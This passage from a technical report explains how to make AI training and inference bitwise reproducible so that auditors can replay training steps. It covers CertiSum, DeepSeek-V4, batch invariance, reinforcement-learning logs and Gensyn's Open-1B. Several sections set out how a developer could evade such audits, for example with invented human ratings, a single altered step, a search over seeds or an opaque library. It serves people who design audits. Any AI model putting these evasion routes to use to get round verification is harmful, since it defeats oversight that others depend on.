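|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₙbₙ| < 2²⁴

No partial sum can then exceed 2²⁴, whatever the order of addition, so the chip never has to round. The absolute values are necessary because large positive and negative products can cancel to give a small total even when an earlier partial sum was large enough to be rounded.

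With equal scales, the condition holds for any sum of up to 116,508 products. It can fail when scales vary, because all entries must be multiples of the smallest unit. If one block in each row has a scale 1,024 times larger than the others, and the two blocks line up, a single product can reach 144 × 2²⁰, about nine times the limit. In a test on web text, 99.2% of matrix product results met the condition.

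Checking the condition directly would take as much work as computing the sum itself, so CertiSum checks an upper bound instead. The sum of the absolute products cannot exceed the largest absolute value in one row times the total of the absolute values in the other. CertiSum collects these figures while converting the numbers to four bits. If it cannot confirm the condition with this bound or two tighter ones, it recomputes the result exactly, for example with much longer integers.

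CertiSum uses the exact methods for more of the arithmetic than a reader might infer from the figure of 99.2%. It applies them directly to attention and to nearly all the products that make up the weight gradients, because the quick check rarely succeeds there. These operations account for 46% to 68% of the matrix arithmetic in a training step.

Exact sums also give the same result under any parallelism layout, as long as the chips don't round their partial sums before combining them. Suppose one chip holds 2²⁴ + 1 and another holds −2²⁴. The total is 1, but if the first chip rounds its partial sum to 32-bit floating point, the total becomes 0. CertiSum keeps the partial sums exact until the end. It also assigns numbers to blocks by their position in the full matrix, so dividing the matrix among more chips doesn't change the blocks' scales.

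To test CertiSum across vendors, Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. They ran the test on one GPU and then on four, with both web text and program code. The losses were identical at every step, and so were the final weights and optimizer states. With the vendors' own matrix libraries, the losses on code differed by up to 20%. On AMD GPUs, they also ran CertiSum in the test that changed the layout every 40 steps, where ordinary arithmetic had diverged at step 41, and it gave the same bits as an uninterrupted run on one GPU.

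The exact sums lengthened training steps by 11.8% to 60.5% on larger inputs and by up to 77.3% on smaller ones. On the larger inputs, CertiSum was still at least as fast as ordinary BF16 training. These timings are for web text on AMD GPUs. Training on program code increased CertiSum's step time by a further 16% to 22%, mainly because it required more checking and exact recomputation.

### Comparing the methods

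Rhyner and colleagues compare CertiSum with earlier systems, including Megatron Core, Open-1B, EasyScale (which keeps results the same when the number of GPUs changes) and ExBLAS (a library that computes every sum exactly). The table shows part of their comparison and adds the rounding log.

| Method | Same bits in another layout | Same bits on other chips | Reported slowdown | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
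| Megatron Core | No | No | 2% | 8-bit and 4-bit |
| EasyScale | If the number of data-parallel GPUs changes | Only among NVIDIA GPUs | Under 1%, but 236% across GPU types | Not reported |
| Rounding log of Srivastava and colleagues | Not tested | Three NVIDIA types | 20% to 40%, plus storage | 32-bit |
| Open-1B | Claimed for data parallelism | Yes | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long | 8-bit and 16-bit |
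| ExBLAS | Argued but not tested for training | Yes | Matrix products up to 16 times as long | 64-bit |
| CertiSum | Yes | AMD and NVIDIA | 11.8% to 60.5% | 4-bit |

The slowdowns are only roughly comparable, since each has its own baseline and workload.

Arithmetic that needs no log keeps the process record no larger than for an ordinary replay, leaves no rounding entries to falsify, and lets an auditor replay a step on fewer chips than the developer used. But CertiSum so far works only for 4-bit training. Rhyner and colleagues expect it could be adapted to other formats in the same family, though the quick check would succeed less often with 8-bit numbers. A developer who trains in BF16 would need another method, such as the one behind Open-1B. Developers have to adopt either method before training starts, because neither can make an ordinary run reproducible afterwards.

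In June 2026, Su and colleagues justified their tolerance on gradients by arguing that exact replay was hard to deploy in optimised training. CertiSum weakens that argument for 4-bit training, where an auditor could now detect a single altered document in any step they replay. The auditor would still have to replay the step that used the altered document, and CertiSum does not improve the odds of picking that step at random.

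### Longer runs and larger clusters

The tests of both methods were far smaller than a commercial training run. Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for about 78,000 steps, but the model is tiny by current standards, and they left distributed training to future work. CertiSum's tests used a much larger model but never more than four GPUs. Its cross-vendor test covered about 800,000 tokens, compared with 300 billion for OPT-175B's training run, and the four-GPU layout did not split any sum between GPUs. Nobody has yet shown that a run can both move between vendors and switch to a layout that splits sums between GPUs.

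A short test can miss a rare fault. If one step in 1,000 produced a mismatch, a 200-step test would have an 82% chance of passing, but a run of 100,000 steps would contain about 100 mismatches. Rhyner and colleagues also prove mathematically that CertiSum's results are exact, which is stronger evidence than the test alone. But the proof assumes that the chip returns the exact answer whenever its 32-bit format can hold it, and they say this has to be checked for each platform. It also assumes that every operation outside the exact sums gives the same bits on all the hardware.

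The time each step takes may also change over a long run. CertiSum's tests started from a model that was already trained, so they don't show how often sums would pass the quick check early in training. If the scales varied more then, the results would still be exact but the steps would take longer. The tests' two hundred steps are too few to show whether months of training with CertiSum's 4-bit attention would produce as capable a model as the methods developers use now.

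Exact arithmetic also does not prevent errors from defective chips. If a faulty GPU silently corrupts one step, a full replay on healthy machines will differ from that point on. The auditor then has to restart from the developer's next recorded checkpoint and investigate the faulty interval separately.

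## Repeatable training at DeepSeek and in reinforcement learning

An auditor who uses the same machines and software as the developer needs only run-to-run determinism, not arithmetic like CertiSum's, which gives the same bits on different hardware. DeepSeek built run-to-run determinism into the training software for some of the largest open models. The larger of its two V4 models has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, 110 times as many as Meta planned for OPT-175B. *DeepSeek-V4* describes kernels that should give identical bits in pre-training, in later training stages and in everyday use of the finished model.

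DeepSeek made its training repeatable for its own engineers. If the loss spikes, they can repeat the run up to that point and look for a numerical cause or a faulty machine. Qiang and colleagues describe deterministic training as increasingly standard in the industry. Two of them work at ByteDance, the company behind OpGuard.

### Three fixes in the backward pass

According to DeepSeek, the variation arose mainly in the backward pass, and its engineers changed three parts of that computation.

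The first was attention, where the processors inside a GPU had used atomic additions to combine their contributions to the gradient. Now each processor has a separate buffer, and the program adds up the buffers in a fixed order at the end.

The second was the expert layers. DeepSeek-V4 is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. In the larger model, each token uses 49 billion of the 1.6 trillion weights. The experts sit on different GPUs, and in the backward pass several GPUs write results to the same buffer on a receiving GPU. If their positions in the buffer aren't fixed in advance, the order of the results, and therefore the order of addition, depends on timing. DeepSeek's software sets the order of the tokens on each sending GPU beforehand and gives each sender a separate part of the buffer.

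The third was a matrix product in the model's hyper-connections, which widen the path that carries information between layers. This product has only 24 output columns, too few to occupy a whole GPU when the batch is small, so the program splits each sum among several processors. Each processor now writes out its partial sum, and a second kernel adds the parts in order.

All three changes let the processors keep working in parallel and control only how their results are combined. DeepSeek calls the overhead of its kernels "minimal" but gives no figure, and it does not claim that the run would produce the same weights on another type of chip. It released the finished weights but no training transcript, so outsiders cannot replay a single step. A replay would require details that are easy to overlook, such as the random numbers used in rounding. To reduce network traffic, DeepSeek rounds the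 expert gradients to 16 bits stochastically, with chance deciding whether a number goes up or down. The report is good evidence that deterministic training is practical for a large developer, but nobody outside the company can use it to check how DeepSeek trained these models.

### What a fixed order costs

Published measurements from other groups give a better idea of how much determinism slows training. DASH, a scheduling method from Qiang and colleagues, recovers some of the throughput that deterministic attention loses while processors wait for one another.

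Suppose four processors each have to add a contribution to each of four pieces of the gradient, and all of them start with piece 1. If the order of addition is fixed, the fourth processor has to wait for the other three. DASH staggers the work, so the processors go through the pieces in the orders 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123. No two processors need the same piece at the same time, and the order of addition for each piece is still the same in every run.

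Language models need a different schedule, because each token can attend only to earlier ones and some processors therefore have less to do. Let n be the number of processors, c the time to compute one contribution and r the time to add it. In Qiang and colleagues' simplified model, each attention head takes about

n · (c + r)

with the ordinary deterministic schedule, and

(n + 1) · (c + r) / 2

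if the long and short jobs are paired evenly. For large n, that is nearly twice as fast. The real gain was at most 1.28-fold, partly because processors need time to signal one another and because the more complicated schedule can run out of the GPU's fastest memory. Even if this gain applied where the loss was greatest, at 37.9%, deterministic attention would still run about a fifth slower than the ordinary version (0.621 × 1.28 ≈ 0.79).

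Attention is only part of a training step, however. DASH made deterministic training about 5% faster on average over a whole layer, forwards and backwards, which Qiang and colleagues say matches their experience on thousands of GPUs. When they repeated one backward pass ten times, the deterministic kernel, which uses a fixed order, produced identical gradients every time, while the ordinary kernel's gradients differed by up to 0.0005 on average.

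### Switches that do not cover everything

Many developers rely on the deterministic mode of their training software, which may have gaps. AMD documents a gap in its own software, whose two switches for deterministic training do not affect the special kernels AMD wrote for DeepSeek-V4's architecture. AMD trained a small eight-layer version twice with both switches on and still found variation between runs in the backward pass of the hyper-connections and in that of the faster attention kernels, which use atomic additions. DeepSeek had needed its own fixes in the same two areas.

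AMD found a configuration that does repeat exactly, but it uses a basic form of attention that stores a score for every pair of tokens, so it fits only short texts. The guide calls it "a correctness harness, not a training recipe." AMD's test also compared only the losses that the two runs printed, and the embedding bug at ByteDance showed that runs with identical losses can have different weights.

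A log entry showing that deterministic mode was on is therefore weak evidence that a replay will match. Before the audit, the developer and auditor should run the same steps twice on the real configuration and compare hashes of the weights and optimizer state. If the hashes differ, a later mismatch would not show that the developer was dishonest.

### When the model writes its own training data

Pre-training uses a fixed collection of text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data. It answers a set of problems, a grader scores the answers, and the trainer makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest version, the update for one generated token y, with x standing for all the text before it, is

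w(t+1) = w(t) + η · A · ∇ log p(y | x)

Here p is the probability the model gave the token, and ∇ log p is the direction in which to move the weights to raise p. The advantage A is positive if the answer scored better than expected and negative if it scored worse.

Rounding differences disrupt reruns more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, where a rerun still uses the same text at the next step. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model generates. The rest of the answer may then differ too, and the model is trained on different text. To replay such a run from its prompts, an auditor has to reproduce the generated text exactly.

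Developers usually generate this text with an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, which processes many requests at once. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen3 model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The company set the model to always choose the most probable token, so the answers should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

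The cause was a lack of batch invariance, not atomic additions, which a language model's forward pass normally doesn't contain. An engine groups requests into batches, and the batch size affects how its kernels split up long sums. Several processors may share one sum in a small batch so that none sits idle, while each processor can take a whole sum in a large batch. The computation is deterministic either way, but a user can't control how many other requests arrive at the same moment.

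Thinking Machines Lab replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 answers were identical. For matrix products, it used one configuration for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. Attention was harder because its sums can run over thousands of earlier tokens and often have to be split. Ordinary software chooses the number of pieces according to how busy the GPU is, so it might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 or two of 500. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces, so it always divides 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

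DeepSeek avoids such splits in attention. One kernel processes each text on a single processor while there are enough texts to fill the GPU. A second kernel spreads each leftover text over several processors but adds the numbers in the same order as the first. For matrix products, DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's library with its own, which in most cases doesn't split sums either. The company calls the overhead for generating text "negligible" but again gives no figure.

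### The falling cost of batch invariance

Thinking Machines Lab had done little to optimise its kernels. Generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel. Later that month, LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, reported a smaller slowdown in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*. *LLM-42* (2026) independently measured SGLang's deterministic mode.

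The lowest figures come from *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026). *Detent* points out that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results start to depend on the batch when the engine switches between kernels according to the batch. Its method finds the few values that this choice depends on, tunes them in advance for the expected workload, and keeps them fixed.

| Source | Test | Reported cost |
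|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B on one GPU | 62% more time, with better attention |
| LMSYS | Qwen3-8B on one GPU | 34% more time on average, with the two faster attention programs |
| *LLM-42* | SGLang's deterministic mode | 24% to 36% lower throughput |
| Xin and colleagues | Two models with 30 and 70 billion weights, on four GPUs | 4% to 17% more time per token |

In their own tests, Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as the ordinary modes, although the largest slowdowns came from overloaded servers. Detent's speed depends on its tuning, and one test took more than four times as long with settings meant for another workload as with the right ones. Another approach, in *CoRun* (2026), keeps the ordinary kernels and pads every batch to a controlled size, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant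 inference.

Batch invariance does not guarantee identical output when the number of GPUs sharing a model changes. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics in 12 configurations, combining three batch sizes with one, two, four or eight GPUs. Ordinary software gave 12 different answers per problem, and batch-invariant kernels gave about eight on average.

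Their solution adds numbers in a fixed tree. With eight partial sums, the order is always

((s₁ + s₂) + (s₃ + s₄)) + ((s₅ + s₆) + (s₇ + s₈))

Two GPUs can each compute half of this expression, and four can each compute one inner pair, without changing the order of operations. All 12 configurations then gave the same answer. The tree and batch-invariant kernels together made generation take 22% to 63% longer.

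The engines' own deterministic modes still have gaps. *Vosti* (2026) compared the raw outputs of vLLM and SGLang bit by bit and found that agreement depended on the model, the attention software and how the engine divided up the work. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's random sampling changed whenever one request in the batch used a different sampling method from the others.

An auditor may be able to avoid the overhead of changing the inference engine. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* leaves the engine as it is and records the batch size, one whole number for each forward pass. In its experiments, the result depended on the number of other requests in the batch but never on their content. With the batch size and the fixed details of hardware and software, an auditor could reproduce the output bit for bit, except where a kernel used atomic additions.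 A busy engine would probably have to record more, because Xin and colleagues found that results can also depend on how much of a prompt the engine has already processed and stored.

### Why developers want an exact match

Developers have their own reason to make reinforcement learning exact. The engine that generates the answers and the program that trains on them are usually separate and round differently, so the trainer may calculate a different probability for a token than the engine used when choosing it. When Xin and colleagues compared an ordinary engine and trainer, the two agreed bit for bit on only 1% to 48% of tokens.

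These small differences can ruin a run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared an ordinary engine with one that matched the trainer exactly. With the ordinary engine, the average reward of a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model began to fall after step 280 and dropped from 0.574 to 0.255, while with the exact engine it rose to 0.753. The trainer had been improving probabilities that the ordinary engine did not use. In a related test on a smaller model, the share of token probabilities that moved in the wrong direction (rising where the advantage was negative or falling where it was positive) was 17.3% with a mismatch and zero with exact agreement.

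Developers can also prevent a collapse by reweighting, in the update, the tokens on which the two programs disagree. Thinking Machines Lab found that this kept training stable, so developers do not strictly need bitwise agreement. But software that provides bitwise agreement is becoming fast enough to be a practical alternative. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments, a full training step with it took at most 4% longer per token than with ordinary software, and in another it took 18% longer.

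An exact match between generator and trainer does not by itself make the whole run repeatable, because the random choices and the backward pass have to repeat as well. LMSYS dealt with both. The model normally picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so SGLang calculates a noise value for each possible token from a seed and chooses the token with the largest

log pᵢ + noiseᵢ

This gives the right probabilities overall, but the same seed always leads to the same choice. For training, LMSYS switched to an older attention program with a deterministic backward pass, turned on Megatron's deterministic mode and fixed the order in which GPUs exchange results. Two separate runs on Qwen3-8B then produced identical curves. Matching hashes of the final weights would have been stronger evidence, and the demonstration was far smaller than a commercial run.

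### What an auditor can recompute

Even with perfect arithmetic, an auditor cannot recompute every input to reinforcement learning, because some inputs come from people or systems outside the developer's control.

| Part of the run | What the auditor can do | What the developer has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Recompute them | Weights, prompts, seeds, engine settings |
| Scores from fixed code, such as a check of a mathematical answer | Recompute them | The code and the correct answers |
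| Scores from a model whose weights the developer saved | Recompute them | Those weights, the grading instructions, seeds |
| Commands in a closed workspace | Run them again, if they always give the same result | The starting files and every command in order |
| Live websites and other outside services | Read the log | The full response and the time |
| Human ratings | Read the log | Each rating and the text it refers to |
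| Scores from another company's model | Read the log | Each request and response |

The developer's design choices determine how much falls into the lower rows. For tasks that simple rules cannot score, DeepSeek uses the model being trained as its own grader. This helps with a replay because the grader's weights are in the checkpoint, though it might worry someone who wants independent grading. A developer that rents its grader from another company does not control updates to it, and the old version may be gone by the time of the audit.

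Tools fall in between, because the same command can give different results. For example, listing the files in a folder gives a different answer after the model has created a new file. *BunshinRL* (2026), a system that speeds up training by reusing earlier tool results, therefore reuses a result only if the command, the task, the workspace and all earlier commands match. An auditor who wants to rerun a command needs the same information.

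To check one step, the auditor would load the checkpoint and work through the recorded answers, recomputing the tokens the model wrote and inserting from the log any text that a website or a person supplied. The auditor would then repeat the update and compare the weights. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) describes a training log that already uses a mask to separate the model's own tokens from tool output. The log stores this mask for each answer, along with the tokens, the reward, and the probabilities at the time of sampling.

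Checking an answer can take much less time than generating it. A model has to write one token at a time, but with a suitable engine it can process a finished text in large blocks and still calculate the same probabilities. In Xin and colleagues' tests of three models, all 512 answers were identical when generated again in other batches, and processing the finished texts gave bit-for-bit identical probabilities. An auditor could process a recorded answer this way and confirm that the seed would have led to each token. This works only with the same model, engine version, type and number of GPUs, and Detent settings. Xin and colleagues have not yet tested it on long tasks with tools.

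### Where the log is the only evidence

DeepSeek already keeps logs of this kind, though it designed them for recovery from interruptions. Its software saves each token as soon as it is generated, so an interrupted answer can continue from the last saved token. Restarting unfinished answers from the beginning would bias the model toward shorter answers, because short ones are more likely to finish before the next interruption. DeepSeek notes that a deterministic engine could avoid this bias by regenerating each answer from the same seed, but this would take more computation than reading the saved tokens.

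For tool use, DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes, isolated environments in which the model can execute commands. Each has a log of every command and its result. After an interruption, the software returns the saved results of finished commands instead of executing them again, because repeating a command that adds a line to a file, for example, would add the line twice. DeepSeek says that it can reproduce any past session from these logs. However, an auditor can't use a replay that takes its results from the log to check whether those results are true, because it would reproduce false ones too.

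The same problem affects every entry that an auditor can only read. Suppose a developer invents human ratings to train a model to recommend a certain company's products. The model did write the rated answers and the trainer did use the ratings, so every token and update will match in a bitwise replay, however many steps the auditor replays. The auditor would need evidence from outside the developer's records, such as the rating company's copy of the scores. For a website, an independent archive might have saved the page on the right day, but a visit months later proves little, since the page may have changed for innocent reasons.

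These records are practical to store. At four bytes for each token and four for its probability, a trillion generated tokens take up 8 terabytes, about half as much as one full checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights. Tool results and copies of workspaces would add to this. Confidentiality may be a bigger concern. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) reports that training the same starting model on the archived answers, in their original order, recovers the whole run's learning curve, and that answers from one model can also train another. Developers therefore have as good a reason to withhold such archives as to keep them. An auditor could use this method as a rough test of whether an archive is genuine, but it does not reproduce the original updates, so it cannot confirm the weights.

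DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, for fields such as mathematics and programming, mostly with reinforcement learning. It then trained the final model to imitate them on text that the final model generated itself. An auditor who replayed only this last stage could confirm that the final model had learned from those specialists, but would not know how the specialists had been trained. A false rating in a specialist's history could still influence the final model, so the developer has to keep the logs of every specialist's run as well as those of the final stage.

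## Open-1B, a run whose every step can be replayed

Gensyn trained Open-1B, a much smaller model than DeepSeek-V4, so that anyone could replay any step. In September 2026 it released the final weights, the whole training dataset, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, a hash for every step, and a program that replays steps on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors. Donaghy and colleagues call the model "fully auditable" and place it a tier above open projects such as OLMo and Marin, which cannot show that their published recipes produced exactly the released weights.

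Open-1B has 1.6 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some program code and scientific text. The run took 80,957 steps on 48 H100 GPUs, eight in each of six machines.

### How Gensyn removed the variation

Every operation in the model uses RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations, which applies one convention wherever chips normally differ. RepOps fixes the reduction order, always rounds a × b + c twice, and sets numbers very close to zero to exactly zero, as Apple GPUs do. It also calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position.

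Some differences between chips are easy to miss. To divide by six, an ordinary processor does the division, but an NVIDIA GPU multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6. On a machine that keeps three digits, 4 / 6 gives 0.667, while 4 × 0.167 gives 0.668. Open-1B's training averages gradients over six batches and six machines, so Gensyn made every chip multiply. Chips also approximate functions such as exponentials in different ways, which can change the results. *Introducing REE*, by Ortega, Decker and Boneville, describes a Gensyn product for running finished models on the same library, RepOps. It says that RepOps rounds key functions correctly, meaning it always returns the representable number closest to the true value.

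Most of the matrix arithmetic doesn't need a fixed order, because Gensyn trained the model with 8-bit whole numbers. The program converts each weight to a whole number between about −127 and 127, multiplied by a shared step size. The GPU then adds up the products in a 32-bit whole-number format, which can hold values up to about 2.1 billion. Each GPU handles 16,384 tokens at a time, and even 16,384 of the largest possible products add up to about 264 million. The sums are therefore exact, as in CertiSum, and the order makes no difference. Other parts of the model, such as the embedding table and the final layer, stay in 16-bit or 32-bit formats and still need the fixed order.

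The training data form a single stream that depends only on the seed and the list of files. One random number generator chooses which of four sources supplies the next document, a second shuffles the files within each source, and a third shuffles the documents within each file. The program joins the documents end to end and cuts the text into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. With 48 GPUs, the first GPU reads windows 0, 48, 96 and so on. With 24, it would read 0, 24, 48 and so on, but the whole batch would contain the same text.

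Gensyn also had to control how GPUs combine their gradients. When it added the same numbers on a single device, the result differed very slightly from that of NVIDIA's communication library. In Gensyn's replacement, the eight GPUs in a machine first exchange their gradients without adding them. Each GPU then adds its assigned pieces in order of GPU number. The six machines combine their results in pairs.

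### Replaying one step

To replay a step, an auditor's computer does the work of all 48 GPUs, one after another. For most of the run, a step works like this:

1. The program loads the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the position in the data stream.
2. It takes the part of the first GPU, runs six small batches of 16,384 tokens forwards and backwards, and averages their gradients.
3. It does the same for the other seven GPUs in the first machine, adding each gradient to a running total, and averages over the eight.
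4. It repeats this for the other five machines.
5. It averages the six results, updates the weights, and compares a hash of the outcome with the published one.

If m₁ to m₆ are the gradients from the six machines, the program adds them in the order

((m₁ + m₂) + (m₃ + m₄)) + (m₅ + m₆)

which is the order the cluster used. It keeps only the two gradients it is currently adding in memory and moves the others to disk, so a modest computer can replay a step that originally occupied 48 GPUs.

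The arithmetic matches on other hardware because the replay imitates the original 48 GPUs, so the auditor has to know the original layout. A run laid out for 24 GPUs would read the same batches, since the data stream doesn't depend on the cluster's size. But each GPU would add up twelve gradients instead of six before combining them with the others, and the last digits would probably differ.

A replay also has to repeat whatever happened when training became unstable. Meta's engineers handled loss spikes in OPT-175B by judgement, but Gensyn used a rule that skipped five updates if the length of the gradient exceeded 5. Donaghy and colleagues report that the rule was triggered twice, at steps 1,782 and 43,737. The longest gradient of the run, 7.06 at step 247, did not trigger it, presumably because it was not active so early in training. An auditor who applied the rule from the first step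 would fail to reproduce the weights of an honest run, so the replay code has to include exceptions like this one.

Engineering problems split the run into seven segments. After each interruption, the cluster restarted from the latest checkpoint and repeated some steps, and Gensyn compared the new hashes with the earlier ones. This tested whether the cluster could reproduce its own work, but not whether other hardware could.

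### What exact arithmetic cost

Donaghy and colleagues measured the slowdown by training the same model on the same data with ordinary PyTorch.

| Tokens per second | 8 GPUs | 48 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, with a hash at every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

Gensyn reports a slowdown of 5.2 to 6.8 times, but this compares 8-bit RepOps with 16-bit PyTorch and leaves out the hashing. With hashing, as in the real run, training took 6.7 to 7.2 times as long as with PyTorch. When both used 16 bits, RepOps took 8.8 to 12.2 times as long. The slowdown was smaller on 48 GPUs than on 8, partly because the cluster's slow network delayed PyTorch more than RepOps. On a faster network, the slowdown might be closer to the figure for 8 GPUs.

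Training took 27.8 days on 48 GPUs, which could have finished in about four days at PyTorch's speed. The GPUs performed about 5% of the arithmetic they are theoretically capable of, compared with 27% to 41% with PyTorch.

Hashing took about 6 of the 28 seconds in a typical step, because the program first copied the data from the GPUs to main memory. Gensyn plans to calculate the hashes on the GPUs, which it expects to remove nearly all of this overhead. Fixing the order of communication added less time. In a separate test, combining gradients across six machines took 2.8 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds with NVIDIA's library. Four machines took only 1.2 seconds. Six took longer because six is not a power of two, so pairing the machines leaves a remainder that requires extra exchanges.

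Exactness also affected the model's quality indirectly. After 400 billion tokens, Open-1B's loss was about 0.2 higher than that of the 16-bit PyTorch version. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so a difference of 0.2 means that these probabilities were typically about 18% lower. If the loss continued along the curves that Donaghy and colleagues fitted to it, Open-1B would need four or five times as many tokens to make up the difference. The 8-bit format, rather than the fixed order, is probably the cause, but Gensyn chose 8 bits because reproducible 16-bit training would have been about 1.6 times slower.

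Open-1B averaged 25.4 on ten benchmarks, while OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size, averaged 31.9. OLMo 2 1B trained on ten times as many tokens. Donaghy and colleagues say that limited resources and the overhead of exact arithmetic kept them from training longer.

### Sharing the audit

In speed tests with 8 H100s and no hashing, each GPU processed about 5,260 tokens a second. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a 4.7-million-token step from the main part of the run. Steps in the last tenth of the run use batches twice as large and would take half an hour. Replaying the whole run would take one H100 nearly two and a half years, and a laptop much longer.

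If the developer altered only one step, an auditor who checks 300 of the 80,957 steps at random has about a 0.4% chance of finding it. A single step can contain thousands of documents, far more than a backdoor needs.

Gensyn therefore proposes dividing the run among many auditors. The idea comes from open-source software, where different people check different parts of a large program. Auditors do not have to agree on a tolerance, because every replay is exact. If every step matches its published hash, the declared data and code must lead to the released weights, so auditors do not need to trust Gensyn's account of what its cluster did.

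Somebody would have to assign the steps to auditors. If auditors picked steps at random, the first 80,957 checks would miss about 37% of the steps. Covering every step this way would take about 960,000 checks on average, nearly 12 times the 80,957 needed.

The auditors might also be dishonest. If someone reports a mismatch, anyone can repeat that step and see whether the report is right. A report that a step matched is harder to rely on, because the auditor may not have run anything, or may be working for the developer. Suppose the developer altered one step, one auditor in ten gives false reports, and three auditors chosen at random check each step. The chance that all three auditors of the altered step are dishonest is 0.1³, or one in 1,000, but the audit takes three times as much computation as it would with one auditor per step.

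Before Open-1B's release, Hatta wrote requirements for reproducible AI, suggesting that an independent body repeat training runs and publish the resulting hashes. Testers already do the same with software builds for the Debian operating system. Hatta also accepts that outsiders may be able to check only samples of a very large run.

Gensyn's technical report, released with the model, does not include the number of steps that outsiders had checked. Without a public count, readers know that the run can be audited but not how much of it has passed an audit.

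### Steps between checkpoints

The estimate of 15 minutes holds only for the first step after a checkpoint. An auditor can use the published hashes to confirm the state of the model at every step, but cannot recover the weights from them. To check the fiftieth step after a checkpoint, the auditor has to start at the checkpoint and replay the 49 earlier steps first. Checking a randomly chosen step means replaying 50.5 steps on average, which takes about 12 and a half hours on an H100.

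This makes spot checks much slower. Three hundred separate checks would take about 160 days on one H100, compared with a little over three days if a checkpoint existed for every step. An auditor could save time by checking only the steps that directly follow a checkpoint, but a dishonest developer would expect this and alter a different step.

The missing checkpoints add no work to a complete audit, however, because auditors have to replay every step anyway. The natural share for one auditor is an interval of 100 steps, which takes an H100 about 25 hours to replay in the main part of the run. The run has 810 such intervals, the last one shorter. With one H100 per interval, the audit could finish in about two days, allowing for the larger batches at the end.

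Open-1B stores each weight in two bytes, along with two running averages of four bytes each, so a full checkpoint takes up about 16 gigabytes. Saving one every 100 steps takes about 13 terabytes, and saving one every step would take 1.3 petabytes. Auditors could also save states as they replay the run and pass them on. Someone who received the state at step 50 could check its hash against the published one and start from there, without having to trust whoever supplied it.

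If an auditor finds a mismatch at step 30 of an interval, they can't check the remaining 70 steps, because they no longer have the weights that the developer's next step started from. Gensyn would have to supply the missing state or explain the mismatch. A faulty chip would be an unlikely explanation. At the rate that the AEGIS monitoring system measured in production, a run of this size, about 32,000 GPU-hours, has a less than 2% chance of even one detected incident of silent corruption.

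### The runs before the released one

The published hashes cover the successful run, but Donaghy and colleagues also describe earlier failed attempts. In one, the gradients in the first part of the model became more than a thousand times too large after about 2,000 steps.

The cause was the step size that converts weights to 8-bit numbers. The optimizer was adjusting it along with the weights, and it drifted until it was wider than the range of the weights themselves. Most weights then rounded to the same few values. Gensyn's solution was to stop training the step size and calculate it afresh at every step:

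step size = 2 · (average of |w|) / √q

where q is the largest whole number in the 8-bit format. This lengthened each step by about 2%, whereas switching off the 8-bit format would have lengthened it by about 70%. DeepSeek's stochastic rounding is a more common remedy for instability in low precision. Gensyn avoided it because the random numbers would also have had to be reproducible.

In another attempt, the gradients began to grow slowly after about 116 billion tokens. The 8-bit attention code was returning zero for part of the gradient, and another part of the model was compensating. Gensyn corrected the scale of the calculation and removed the parameter that had been growing. Those 116 billion tokens were 29% of the number used in the released run, and at the same speed would have taken about eight days on 48 GPUs.

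An auditor who replays all 80,957 steps learns nothing about these attempts, although they would count towards a limit on computation. The public knows about them only because the developer chose to describe them, as with OPT-175B's run 11.

A developer could also train several models on the declared data with different seeds, publish the one with a convenient flaw, and hide the other attempts. Every step of the published model's training would still replay perfectly. Open-1B's seed is 42, which programmers often use by default, so it does not look like the result of a search.

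### The library behind the audit

Gensyn's technical report calls RepOps "proprietary", although it also lists the library among its contributions to open-source AI. This is a problem for the audit because the cluster and the auditors all use RepOps. If the library made an undeclared change to the gradients, the original run and every replay would include it, and all the hashes would match even if thousands of people audited the whole run.

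Auditors would need to read the library's source code or test its results against other software. The 8-bit matrix products would be easy to test because a sum of whole numbers has only one right answer, so any correct library must match RepOps exactly. The floating-point operations would be harder to test because ordinary software rounds them differently, and the auditor would again need a tolerance. Hatta argues that the developer should distribute any software layer that hides the differences between chips. For Open-1B, this would help most if the licence let independent programmers inspect RepOps and write their own version.

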